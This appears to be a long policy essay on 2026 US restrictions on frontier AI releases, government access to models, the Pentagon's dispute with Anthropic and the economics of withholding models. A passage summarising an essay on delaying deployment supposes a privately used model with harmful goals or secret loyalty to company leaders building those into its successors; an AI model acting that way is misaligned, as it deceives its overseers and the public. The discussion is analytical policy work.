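Other statutes fit no better. The department could list model parameters as a controlled item, but in May 2025 the Trump administration repealed the rule that did so. The Treasury can use its sanctions powers against some cloud services, but those powers exclude "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. The company Legion Legaltech made this argument when it sued over the order on 23 June.

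Even if the courts accepted the whole theory, export law would be a poor tool for keeping a capability from the public, because it restricts foreigners. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that checked passports could obey the same order and still sell to more than 300 million people. The capability would then still be public by the tests used here, though people abroad might find that unfair.

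### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

For GPT-5.6, the government made a request to OpenAI rather than issuing an order. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July, a day before the general release, that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed.

By mid-July, according to Constantin, the companies also needed government approval for the partner lists of their standing programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its OpenAI equivalent, Daybreak.

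Government records confirm that officials approved customers by name. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of documents that the government produced in a lawsuit. The index lists 28 messages in which officials told AI laboratories which partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, and the latest 17 September. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists. The approvals therefore continued for at least twelve weeks, long after GPT-5.6 went on sale, but the index doesn't identify the models.

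The framework that the June order called for is a seven-page document dated 31 July. An official announced its completion (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wanted it published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A small developer therefore can't find out whether its next model will need a review, while its largest competitors probably can.

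The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also requested the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. The two sides reached an agreement on documents later that month, but the government then refused to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 60 pages it had found, arguing that disclosure could gravely damage national security. As of early December 2026, the framework was still not public.

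The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary safety commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the White House published deadlines for these commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists a deadline of 31 December for an external auditor and an internal monitoring team, and 31 January for minimum standards for technical controls. None of the listed deadlines concerns who may use a model or when the public gets it.

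### What the Constitution allows

American law makes it hard to suppress research that the government did not pay for. The rules on classified information cover only what the government owns, produces or controls. An official cannot classify a company's discovery just because it seems alarming, although separate statutes let the government impose secrecy on some private nuclear research and patent applications. The government can also classify a model that a company builds for it under contract, and whatever its own agencies do with any model.

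Blocking publication is even harder, because courts nearly always refuse to allow a prior restraint, an order that stops people from publishing something. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. A paper on a new way to train models would pose a much less immediate threat to life than most of what the government has tried to suppress.

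Models are less clearly protected as speech than papers are. Around 2000, two federal appeals courts treated the source code of encryption programs as protected speech, although one later withdrew its opinion. Unlike source code, a trained model consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads. A court might well treat selling a model's answers as a service, which the government has much more freedom to regulate. Publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download falls somewhere between publishing a paper and selling a service, so a ban on it would probably face a stronger legal challenge than a ban on selling subscriptions.

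Officials also need legal authority to impose binding rules. An agency must usually point to a statute, publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the resulting rule in court. A voluntary scheme avoids these requirements. Just Security argues that judges would quickly have stopped a compulsory permit system built on the June order, because the order cites no statute that could support one.

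These protections are therefore strongest for a company that wants to publish and is willing to sue. They do little for customers when a company agrees to keep its model private, unless officials obtained that agreement through threats. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that the government may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for it. Such threats are difficult to prove when the company has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

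China and the EU have more explicit powers. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The rule exempts models not offered to the public, so the Chinese state can keep a capability from citizens while its own agencies use it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but doesn't require permission in advance. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify regulators, test the model, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists these duties among the possible causes of delay. The European Commission can fine developers that break the rules and demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. The act doesn't cover AI systems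 used only for military or national security purposes, so European governments could also keep using a withdrawn model for those purposes.

### Is it licensing?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the United States ahead in AI, and officials have continued to describe companies' participation as voluntary. They say the order against Anthropic was a last resort in an emergency. Sacks argued that with only 30 days of early access, companies could take part without delaying their releases.

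Critics on the left and right reject this. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the export order worked as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. Its main complaint was that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded that developers now needed the government's permission.

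The critics are right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to sell a product, and officials asked it to wait until they approved, much as a licence would have required. The autumn releases are harder to judge, because officials may have approved them in private or simply not objected. The real test would be whether a company could release a covered model against the government's wishes without consequences, and no company is known to have tried this since June.

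An ordinary licensing system might leave the public better off, because it would have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government be required to give Congress written findings within 48 hours of an emergency order, and that such orders expire after thirty days unless new evidence justifies renewal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism, only days before the letter arrived. Laws like these would give the government a stronger legal basis for stopping a release, but would make it harder to keep one stopped for a year.

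The largest companies may not be in a hurry for such a law. Just Security suggests they gain from informal arrangements, since they help write the rules and can become trusted partners, while newcomers struggle to catch up. OpenAI has complained about the approval process, but it has also said it will push for mandatory evaluations.

### Does delaying public release make people safer?

A government that delays a model's release usually leaves the developer free to keep using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, by a member of the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that this is backwards, because the company can use each private model to build the next. If one of these models has harmful goals, or secretly serves a few of the company's leaders, it can build the same goals or loyalty into its successors, and a check on whether the latest model is safe to sell may come too late.

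A long delay also leaves everyone else less able to respond. Safety researchers can't study the best models, voters and politicians don't know what AI can do, and a few people have tools nobody else can match. Giving officials early access helps only a little. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company and a few senior officials see rapid progress while the public uses models that are months old, and this contributes to a poor response. A footnote in the essay suggests that once models can nearly automate AI research, companies should release each one publicly before using it for that research.

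The essay acknowledges that public models help competitors, who can use them for research or distil them, which speeds up AI development everywhere. It calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, though its guess is that the benefits are greater. It also accepts that delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It argues that the effect over several years is less certain, partly because a society that meets new capabilities in large jumps has less chance to prepare for each one.

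There is a good case for giving defenders a model first when it is much better at finding software flaws than anything already on sale. The flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found still needed patches, and each week that public release was delayed gave the partners more time to write and install them. But the benefit shrinks as the delay continues, because the easiest and most dangerous flaws are likely to get attention first and attackers will eventually get a similar model from another company.

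The harm from a delay, by contrast, grows with its length. A company's internal models cannot get very far ahead in thirteen days, and the public loses little by learning about a model two weeks late. After a year, the company could have used its private model to build several successors. A short head start for defenders is therefore consistent with most of the essay's argument. A long delay is much harder to justify unless the company also holds back its own use, and the June order contains no such provision.

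The Fable 5 shutdown did badly on both counts. It took the models away from defenders as well as attackers, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* forcefully argues. If Anthropic was right about competing models, attackers had other tools anyway. The shutdown did interfere with internal use, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. The essay acknowledges that this may have slowed the company's internal deployment a little, though it didn't delay development.

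Biology may call for a different answer from cybersecurity. The essay suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology, since nobody can patch a human body like a server. But refusing dangerous biological requests would hurt defenders less than similar refusals would in cybersecurity. This favours releasing the model with filters over delaying it for everyone, although filters, unlike a head start, have no obvious end date.

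## Do governments have better AI than the public?

In cybersecurity, at least one US agency had a better model than the public for about two months in 2026. In office work and ordinary software, American officials have more often had older or more limited tools than those available to anyone with a subscription. There is no public evidence that a government owns a stronger model than the AI companies do, though an agency could have private access to a company's model.

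### Agencies that had Mythos early

In April 2026, two people told Mills that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. One said that other parts of the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, were using it too. It was unclear what the NSA did with the model, but most other users were looking for flaws in their own networks, and the NSA may have been doing the same.

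In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) presented this as a story about attacks on other people's networks. But the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and according to *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), it was unclear whether the NSA had used the engineers or the model in any hacking.

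The two reports together make it likely that the NSA used Mythos for real work before the public could buy anything similar. The NSA would hardly have needed six of the developer's engineers just to check the model for dangers. The evidence that it used Mythos to attack anyone is much weaker.

Other agencies seem to have been testing the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly doing so in April. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, whose main job is to evaluate models. It is unknown whether British spies also used Mythos in their own work.

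One case falls between a safety evaluation and real use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported a US official's statement that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems. This was a red-team exercise, in which friendly testers play the part of attackers. It was closer to real use than a safety evaluation would be because it tested the systems rather than the model, and looking for holes in one's own network is a normal part of defending it.

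CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, had no access to Mythos in April, two people told Mills. Anthropic had only briefed the agency on what the model could do. The Treasury was still negotiating for access, and the White House's national cyber director was among those trying to get it for more civilian agencies. JPMorganChase did have access, so it had a better tool for finding software flaws than CISA, which advises banks on cyberattacks.

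The NSA's lead over the public lasted at least 51 days, from 19 April, when Mills's story appeared, to 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. It lasted 63 days if the NSA got Mythos on the day Project Glasswing began, and longer if it got access earlier. This is a moderate gap, though it may still be open for offensive cyber work, which Fable's safeguards block. No report describes an agency using Mythos in those weeks to make a game, run a large software project or do scientific research. The early access in the June executive order could give officials further short leads.

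### What most officials can use

Most government employees work outside the NSA and can use only the models that their department has approved. In the US military, these are usually the models on GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial AI tools. The Pentagon launched it on 9 December 2025 with a single product, a version of Google's Gemini.

The portal passed one million users within two months, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million by 2 July. Officials were still giving 1.7 million in late September, so either growth had nearly stopped or they were repeating an old number. About half a million people used the portal nearly every day, a senior official said in *GenAI.mil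 attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

The choice of models grew more slowly. Around the time of the launch, the Pentagon signed an agreement to add Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would be added too. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to arrive in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Both products arrived on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

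That differs from the military's lag behind the public, which has to be measured from the general release of a particular model. The Department of War did not name the model behind ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT. If it was GPT-5.6, which went on sale on 9 July, military users got it 53 days after the public. If it was an older model, they waited longer. Three days after ChatGPT Mil launched, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

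Records for other government systems are patchy too, but three models allow at least a rough comparison:

| Model | General release | Government system | Available there | How long after the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Roughly 18 months later | About 550 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | State Department's internal chatbot | By 27 Feb 2026 | At most 151 days |
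| GPT-5.6, if ChatGPT Mil runs on it | 9 July 2026 | GenAI.mil, for sensitive but unclassified work | 31 Aug 2026 | 53 days |

The GPT-4 figure of eighteen months comes from Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) and is the only one of the three that concerns a classified system. It may include work that Microsoft did before GPT-4 went on sale, in which case the lag was shorter. The Pentagon has since put newer versions of ChatGPT on classified systems, but hasn't published the dates needed for a comparison.

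Officials can also lag behind the public in what they can do with a model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, so the official could not connect it to other software or an inbox, or build agents. However, a different official had said in April that staff had made 100,000 agents on the portal. Those may have been simple assistants for repetitive tasks, or some users may have tools that others lack. One person's estimate of their own productivity is weak evidence, but the missing API matters a lot for large software projects, where an agent has to read, change and test code in many places.

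### Why approval takes months

The Pentagon does not let staff put sensitive information into an ordinary commercial chatbot. It assigns each cloud service an "impact level", which limits how sensitive the data it handles can be. ChatGPT Mil and Grok had to reach Impact Level 5, the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, as Vincent explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

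To get there, engineers build a separate copy of the service. A former defence official who had worked on such approvals told Nextgov/FCW that the engineers must find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil lasted from February to the end of August.

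Deploying AI on classified systems takes extra work. Microsoft's Top Secret version of GPT-4 ran on a network cut off from the internet, so the company could not update it as easily as a public website. Suppliers also need clearance, and Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting.

The Pentagon is trying to reduce these delays. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. ChatGPT Mil missed the 30-day target by more than three weeks even if it launched with GPT-5.6. But later updates will probably be quicker, perhaps much quicker, because the environment already exists.

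The Pentagon's January target also suggests that defence officials did not expect companies to give them ordinary frontier models before everyone else, because it counted from the public release. Even if the Pentagon met its one-month target, its employees could use a new model through personal subscriptions before they could use it at work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude is missing from GenAI.mil because of a dispute over limits on its military use, not because of security checks. The Pentagon had planned to include it, but in autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all limits on how the military could use the model. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*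 (2026).

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government, to get Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

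The State Department, the Treasury and the federal housing agency complied within days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the public could still buy, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had been on sale since April 2025. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called the replacement outdated. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that the switch moved the chatbot's knowledge cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024.

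The military had more to replace, because it had relied on Claude alone for its classified work. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. He said that users of Maven, a military data system run by Palantir, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic himself and had a strong motive to say this, but the military may have lost little, since rivals' models were also near the frontier.

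Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its models. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under a separate law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

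The appeals court held that a supplier can be a risk even if it means no harm. In a dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that this covers any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes the same objection. If the ruling stands, companies that want defence contracts will have a strong reason to sell models with few limits to the government. They have no such reason to relax the safeguards on what they sell to everyone else, so the government's versions could end up with fewer limits than the public's.

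The ban did not cut off the whole government either. The NSA was using Mythos while its parent department argued in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. By August, officials were discussing other sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic, which Judge Lin took as a sign that they did not really fear sabotage.

### How government versions differ

Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025, refuses less than the public Claude. According to the court order, the public version has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see these scores, and the monitoring cannot stop the model from answering.

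Government users also have different rules from the public. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its model to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The remaining limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

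These features of Claude Gov let officials use abilities that the public version has but may refuse to provide, though they don't make the model better at mathematics or programming. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to get around the problem.

A developer could also train a government version on intelligence reports or rare languages, which would add some ability in those subjects. For most other work, the government version may well be worse. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon promised more features later. Grok for Government had several reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" from the start, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The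 military mostly gains security from these products. ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data inside its own environment and does not use it for training, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026).

### Could a government secretly own a stronger model?

Everything so far concerns models that companies made. An intelligence agency might have secretly trained a better one, as governments have developed other technologies in secret.

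The physical evidence is against governments having better AI than the public. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 of them in a single site in Memphis in 2024, and the largest sites have grown a great deal since. El Capitan, the US government's supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 comparable processors and draws around 30 megawatts. The NSA's data centre in Utah was planned for 65 megawatts, while the largest company sites use several hundred. El Capitan could probably train a model better than GPT-4 if weapons scientists gave it up for a few months, but it could not train one that matches the best models of 2026.

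A secret site large enough to compete would need its own substations and cooling plant, which show up in satellite images and utility records, so a government could hide the site's purpose much more easily than the site itself. The site would also need chips from one of very few suppliers, at a time when every large buyer is competing for them.

Hiring would be another problem. Leading researchers can earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, while the ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000. Hegseth's strategy orders the use of special hiring and pay powers to attract AI talent, which suggests that the Pentagon doesn't have enough of it. If a few hundred of the best researchers stopped publishing and left their companies at about the same time, their colleagues would probably notice.

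Officials' behaviour is even better evidence. The Pentagon ran its classified work, where a secret model would have been most useful, on a commercial product, and then spent more than six months replacing it with other commercial products. The NSA used Mythos despite the ban on Anthropic. Before GenAI.mil, the military had what one senior official called "homebrew, bespoke models", from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department lacked the computing capacity for its existing plans. Stanley may not know about every secret programme, and an agency might hide a better model by buying ones it didn't need. But that would be very expensive, and the agency would have to fool most of the government's own AI staff.

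These arguments apply to a government that trains its own model, but much less to one that quietly gets a copy of a company's unreleased model. The company has already bought the chips and hired the researchers, and running a model for a few hundred analysts takes far less computing power than training it. Such a deal could leave no trace in satellite images or job moves. Hegseth's strategy mentions special initiatives in classified annexes, any of which could include such a deal. If somebody discovered a way to train models with much less computing power, outsiders could also no longer infer much from the size of known data centres.

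The evidence is also mostly American. China's government could demand early access to a Chinese company's model with less risk of a lawsuit or a leak than the US government would face. But the best-known Chinese models have trailed the best American ones, so even if China's government secretly had better AI than the Chinese public, it might not be better than what Americans can buy.

If an agency has a private copy of an unreleased model, it is more likely to use it for software and science than for games. The Pentagon project closest to game development is probably Ender's Foundry, part of the January strategy, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. A realistic battle simulator needs many of the same things as a large strategy game, including a world, rules and opponents that behave sensibly. According to the strategy, the project aims to stay ahead of adversaries who use AI.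 Nothing public suggests that the project has better tools for building virtual worlds than a commercial studio can buy.

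## Why would an AI company sell its best model, or keep it?

Most AI companies have good reasons to both sell their best model and use it in-house. A company can use the model to build the next one faster, and pay for that work with the money from sales. Both uses need scarce computing power, so companies usually have to decide how much to devote to each. Keeping the model from the public entirely makes commercial sense only in fairly unusual conditions, and in some of those a government could still be a customer.

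### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

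Seventeen of the 25 researchers shared the forecast about advanced coding and research systems in general, but the group was more divided on whether companies would publicly release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed this question, ten expected companies to keep such models, four expected a public release, and six gave more nuanced answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company.

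The study also counted the interviews in which each reason came up:

| Reasons to keep the model | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, including the risk of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Outsiders' specialised uses | 4 |
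| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

If a company sells a research tool, competitors can buy it and use it to catch up. Computing power used to serve customers is also unavailable for research. A former frontier-company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries. As a reason to sell, a startup founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see growing revenue.

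Government intervention is an odd entry in the right-hand column. Some participants thought officials would stop a company from keeping such a powerful model to itself, but one measure they mentioned was mandatory access for government agencies, which would give the model to officials and no one else. The predictions of "internal" use didn't necessarily exclude agencies either.

The study is better evidence about reasons than about probabilities. The sample was not random, and people who had already thought about self-improving AI were more likely to be included. A single author identified the reasons, and the AI model Claude classified each participant's overall position. The interviews took place before any of the restricted releases of 2026.

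### How much to keep

The researchers' main reasons fit into a simple rule. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing power to divide between its own work and its customers. It gives the first units to its most promising experiments and later ones to less promising experiments, so each extra unit used internally is worth a little less than the one before. The company should keep adding units until

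v(n) = p + f − d

Here v(n) is the value of the nth unit used internally, and p is the price customers would pay for that unit's output. The term f is what a sale adds in funding and market share, because investors like growing revenue and customers who build their work around a model tend to stay. The term d is what the company loses from a sale through distillation and help to rivals. Running costs cancel out because a chip uses about as much electricity for internal work as for customers.

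A hypothetical company has 100 blocks of computing power. Used internally, the first block is worth $10 million a month, and the value falls steadily to $2 million for the hundredth. Customers would pay $6 million a month for a block's output. Each block sold also brings in $2 million through funding and market share, and costs the company $2 million through distillation and help to rivals. Selling a block is therefore worth $6 million a month, about as much as using the fiftieth block internally, so the company keeps fifty blocks and sells the rest.

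The next table changes the numbers, which are in millions of dollars per block per month.

| Situation | Internal value, first to last block | p | f | d | Value of a sale | Blocks kept | Blocks sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 to 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Model gets better at AI research | 12 to 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 75 | 25 |
| Customers also pay more for the better model | 12 to 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
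| Sales help rivals much more than at the start | 10 to 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

The company usually sells some use of the model and keeps some for itself, because its best experiments are worth more than a sale and its worst are worth less. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argued that the incentive to keep models internal would grow as they approached human ability at technical work, which is the case in the second row. But a model that is better at research is often better at customers' work too, and if customers pay more for it, the company may sell as much as before.

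The company would sell nothing only if it valued even its hundredth block at least as highly as a sale. This could happen if sales helped rivals a great deal, as in the last row, or if AI research became so productive that the company's least promising experiment was worth more than a paying customer. Some of the researchers expected roughly the second case. In six interviews, they worried that whoever first automated AI research would pull ahead faster than anyone could follow. A company that believed it was about to do so would have little interest in current sales.

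The choice therefore depends largely on how quickly internal use reaches diminishing returns. In eleven interviews, researchers named computing power as a possible limit on automated research. If they are right, extra computing power will stay valuable inside the company for longer, because AI researchers will have more good ideas than the company can test. That makes keeping the model more attractive, but it also makes the money from selling it more useful, because the company can use it to buy more chips.

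The rule also treats the harm from selling as a cost per block, but a rival that wants to distil a model needs only some of its answers. Most of the harm may therefore come as soon as the model goes on sale, however little of it the company sells. Suppose instead that the harm is a single cost per month. Each block sold then brings in $8 million, so if the company sells at all, it keeps 25 blocks and sells 75. It earns about $225 million a month more from selling those 75 blocks than from using them internally, so it sells all 75 if the harm is less than that and none if the harm is greater.

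On this version, a company could more plausibly withhold a model entirely, and do so quite suddenly. It might sell its models freely for years and then stop when one became too useful to its rivals. But a company with more customers has more revenue to lose, so its rivals' use of the model would have to do it more harm before it stopped selling.

In Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a podcast interview from July, OpenAI's Sam Altman says that much of the company's future computing power will go to serving customers. Even a modest margin on that much revenue would pay for training giant models, and better models would attract more customers. Altman would prefer that rivals didn't distil OpenAI's models, but he doesn't count this among the company's ten biggest worries. Executives have good reason to sound relaxed about competitors, but if Altman meant what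 he said, f is large for OpenAI and d is small, which favours selling.

Altman also admitted that OpenAI had bought too little computing power. A company can fix this over a few years by building more data centres, and serving customers then takes less away from research. Until then, the shortage may limit how much the public can use a new model, even after the company releases it.

### Governments as customers

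The harm a sale does to the company depends on the buyer. An intelligence agency is unlikely to distil a model and start a competing chatbot, and it is good at keeping secrets. In the last row of the table, selling a block to the public gains the company only $2 million after subtracting $6 million of harm. If an agency paid the same price and did no harm, the gain would be $8 million. The company would then keep 25 blocks, sell the agency up to 75, and sell the public none.

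The forecast could therefore come true for commercial reasons, without an order from any government. That would require a model that is dangerous to sell to competitors and an agency willing to pay what the public would have paid. The second condition is hard to meet, because a single agency seldom needs as much computing power as millions of customers do. A company that sold only to agencies would probably have a lot of spare capacity and be strongly tempted to sell it.

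### Selling products instead of the model

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, which the journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote around the end of July 2026, makes a more specific case for keeping models. It argues that a company far ahead of everyone should sell its model at a high markup. If several companies are level, each should sell products built on its models, because competition will have pushed down the price of the models themselves. A company with a narrow lead, as Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, may do best to keep its newest model and use it to build products that competitors can't yet match.

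Kantrowitz saw signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Design, and in the ChatGPT app that includes Codex. These examples are less worrying than they look, because anyone who buys Claude Code can have the model write software. A company that closed its API and sold only such products would annoy other software firms, but the public could still build large software projects.

A company could instead keep its model private and sell only what the model makes. If the model could build complete games, for example, players would benefit from them, but an independent studio could not buy the tool that made them. Nobody outside the company could direct the model to make something the company hadn't thought of.

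A company with a narrow lead has little time to design a product, sell it and win customers' loyalty before rivals have a model that can build the same thing. It also has to know the business. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI companies have far less expertise than their customers in every field except AI, and so have vast incentives to trade. A studio with twenty years of experience probably knows better than OpenAI what makes a strategy game fun, and OpenAI can earn money from that knowledge by selling the studio a model.

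Exclusive use is worth most when a second user would destroy the value. If two investment firms have the same insight about a share price, they compete the profit away, so a model that finds such insights may be worth more in private use than on sale. Drug discovery is partly similar, since only one company can patent a given molecule. But a hospital's project to replace its old software is just as valuable if a bank does the same.

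The other obstacle is existing revenue. Kantrowitz concedes that withholding the best models would probably demolish the companies' API sales just as they prepare to sell shares to the public. According to Podcast Digest (2026), the investor Rory O'Driscoll put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $44 billion in May. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, had risen from 38% to 70%. These figures are second-hand, and some of the revenue comes from subscriptions and products that a company could keep selling. But if they are roughly right, Anthropic was earning a lot from its models even though it already had many competitors at the frontier.

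Price competition has mixed effects. On 9 July, Altman told CNBC (2026) that GPT-5.6 was 54% more efficient than Anthropic's latest model on agentic tasks. If companies compete like this for long, prices fall and internal use becomes relatively more attractive, so Kantrowitz is right on that point. But when rivals sell models almost as good, a company that stops selling its own immediately loses customers to them, and the public loses little capability. Both p and d fall, and it's hard to predict which will fall further.

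If five or six companies have similarly capable models, the public loses access to a capability only if all of them withhold it. Open-weight models make it even harder to keep a capability from the public. A company with a clear lead can withhold one on its own, but Kantrowitz expects a company in that position to sell its best model.

Google, Meta and SpaceX have large incomes from other businesses, so they could afford to give up AI revenue for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic could. Some of Field and colleagues' participants made the same point about research groups inside big technology companies. But Google soon put Argon and Carbon on general sale.

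### What Altman has promised

In the same July podcast, Altman rejected keeping powerful AI within a small group. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, according to Big Technology. He also had no interest in building an application for every industry and wanted OpenAI to provide a platform for others. In an October interview with Politico, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the benefits.

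Such statements are easy to make, and the October one was also a criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. A private email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 is more revealing. In it, he proposed that the company release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman wanted to act before the company Stability or someone else did, because a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes new competitors harder to fund.

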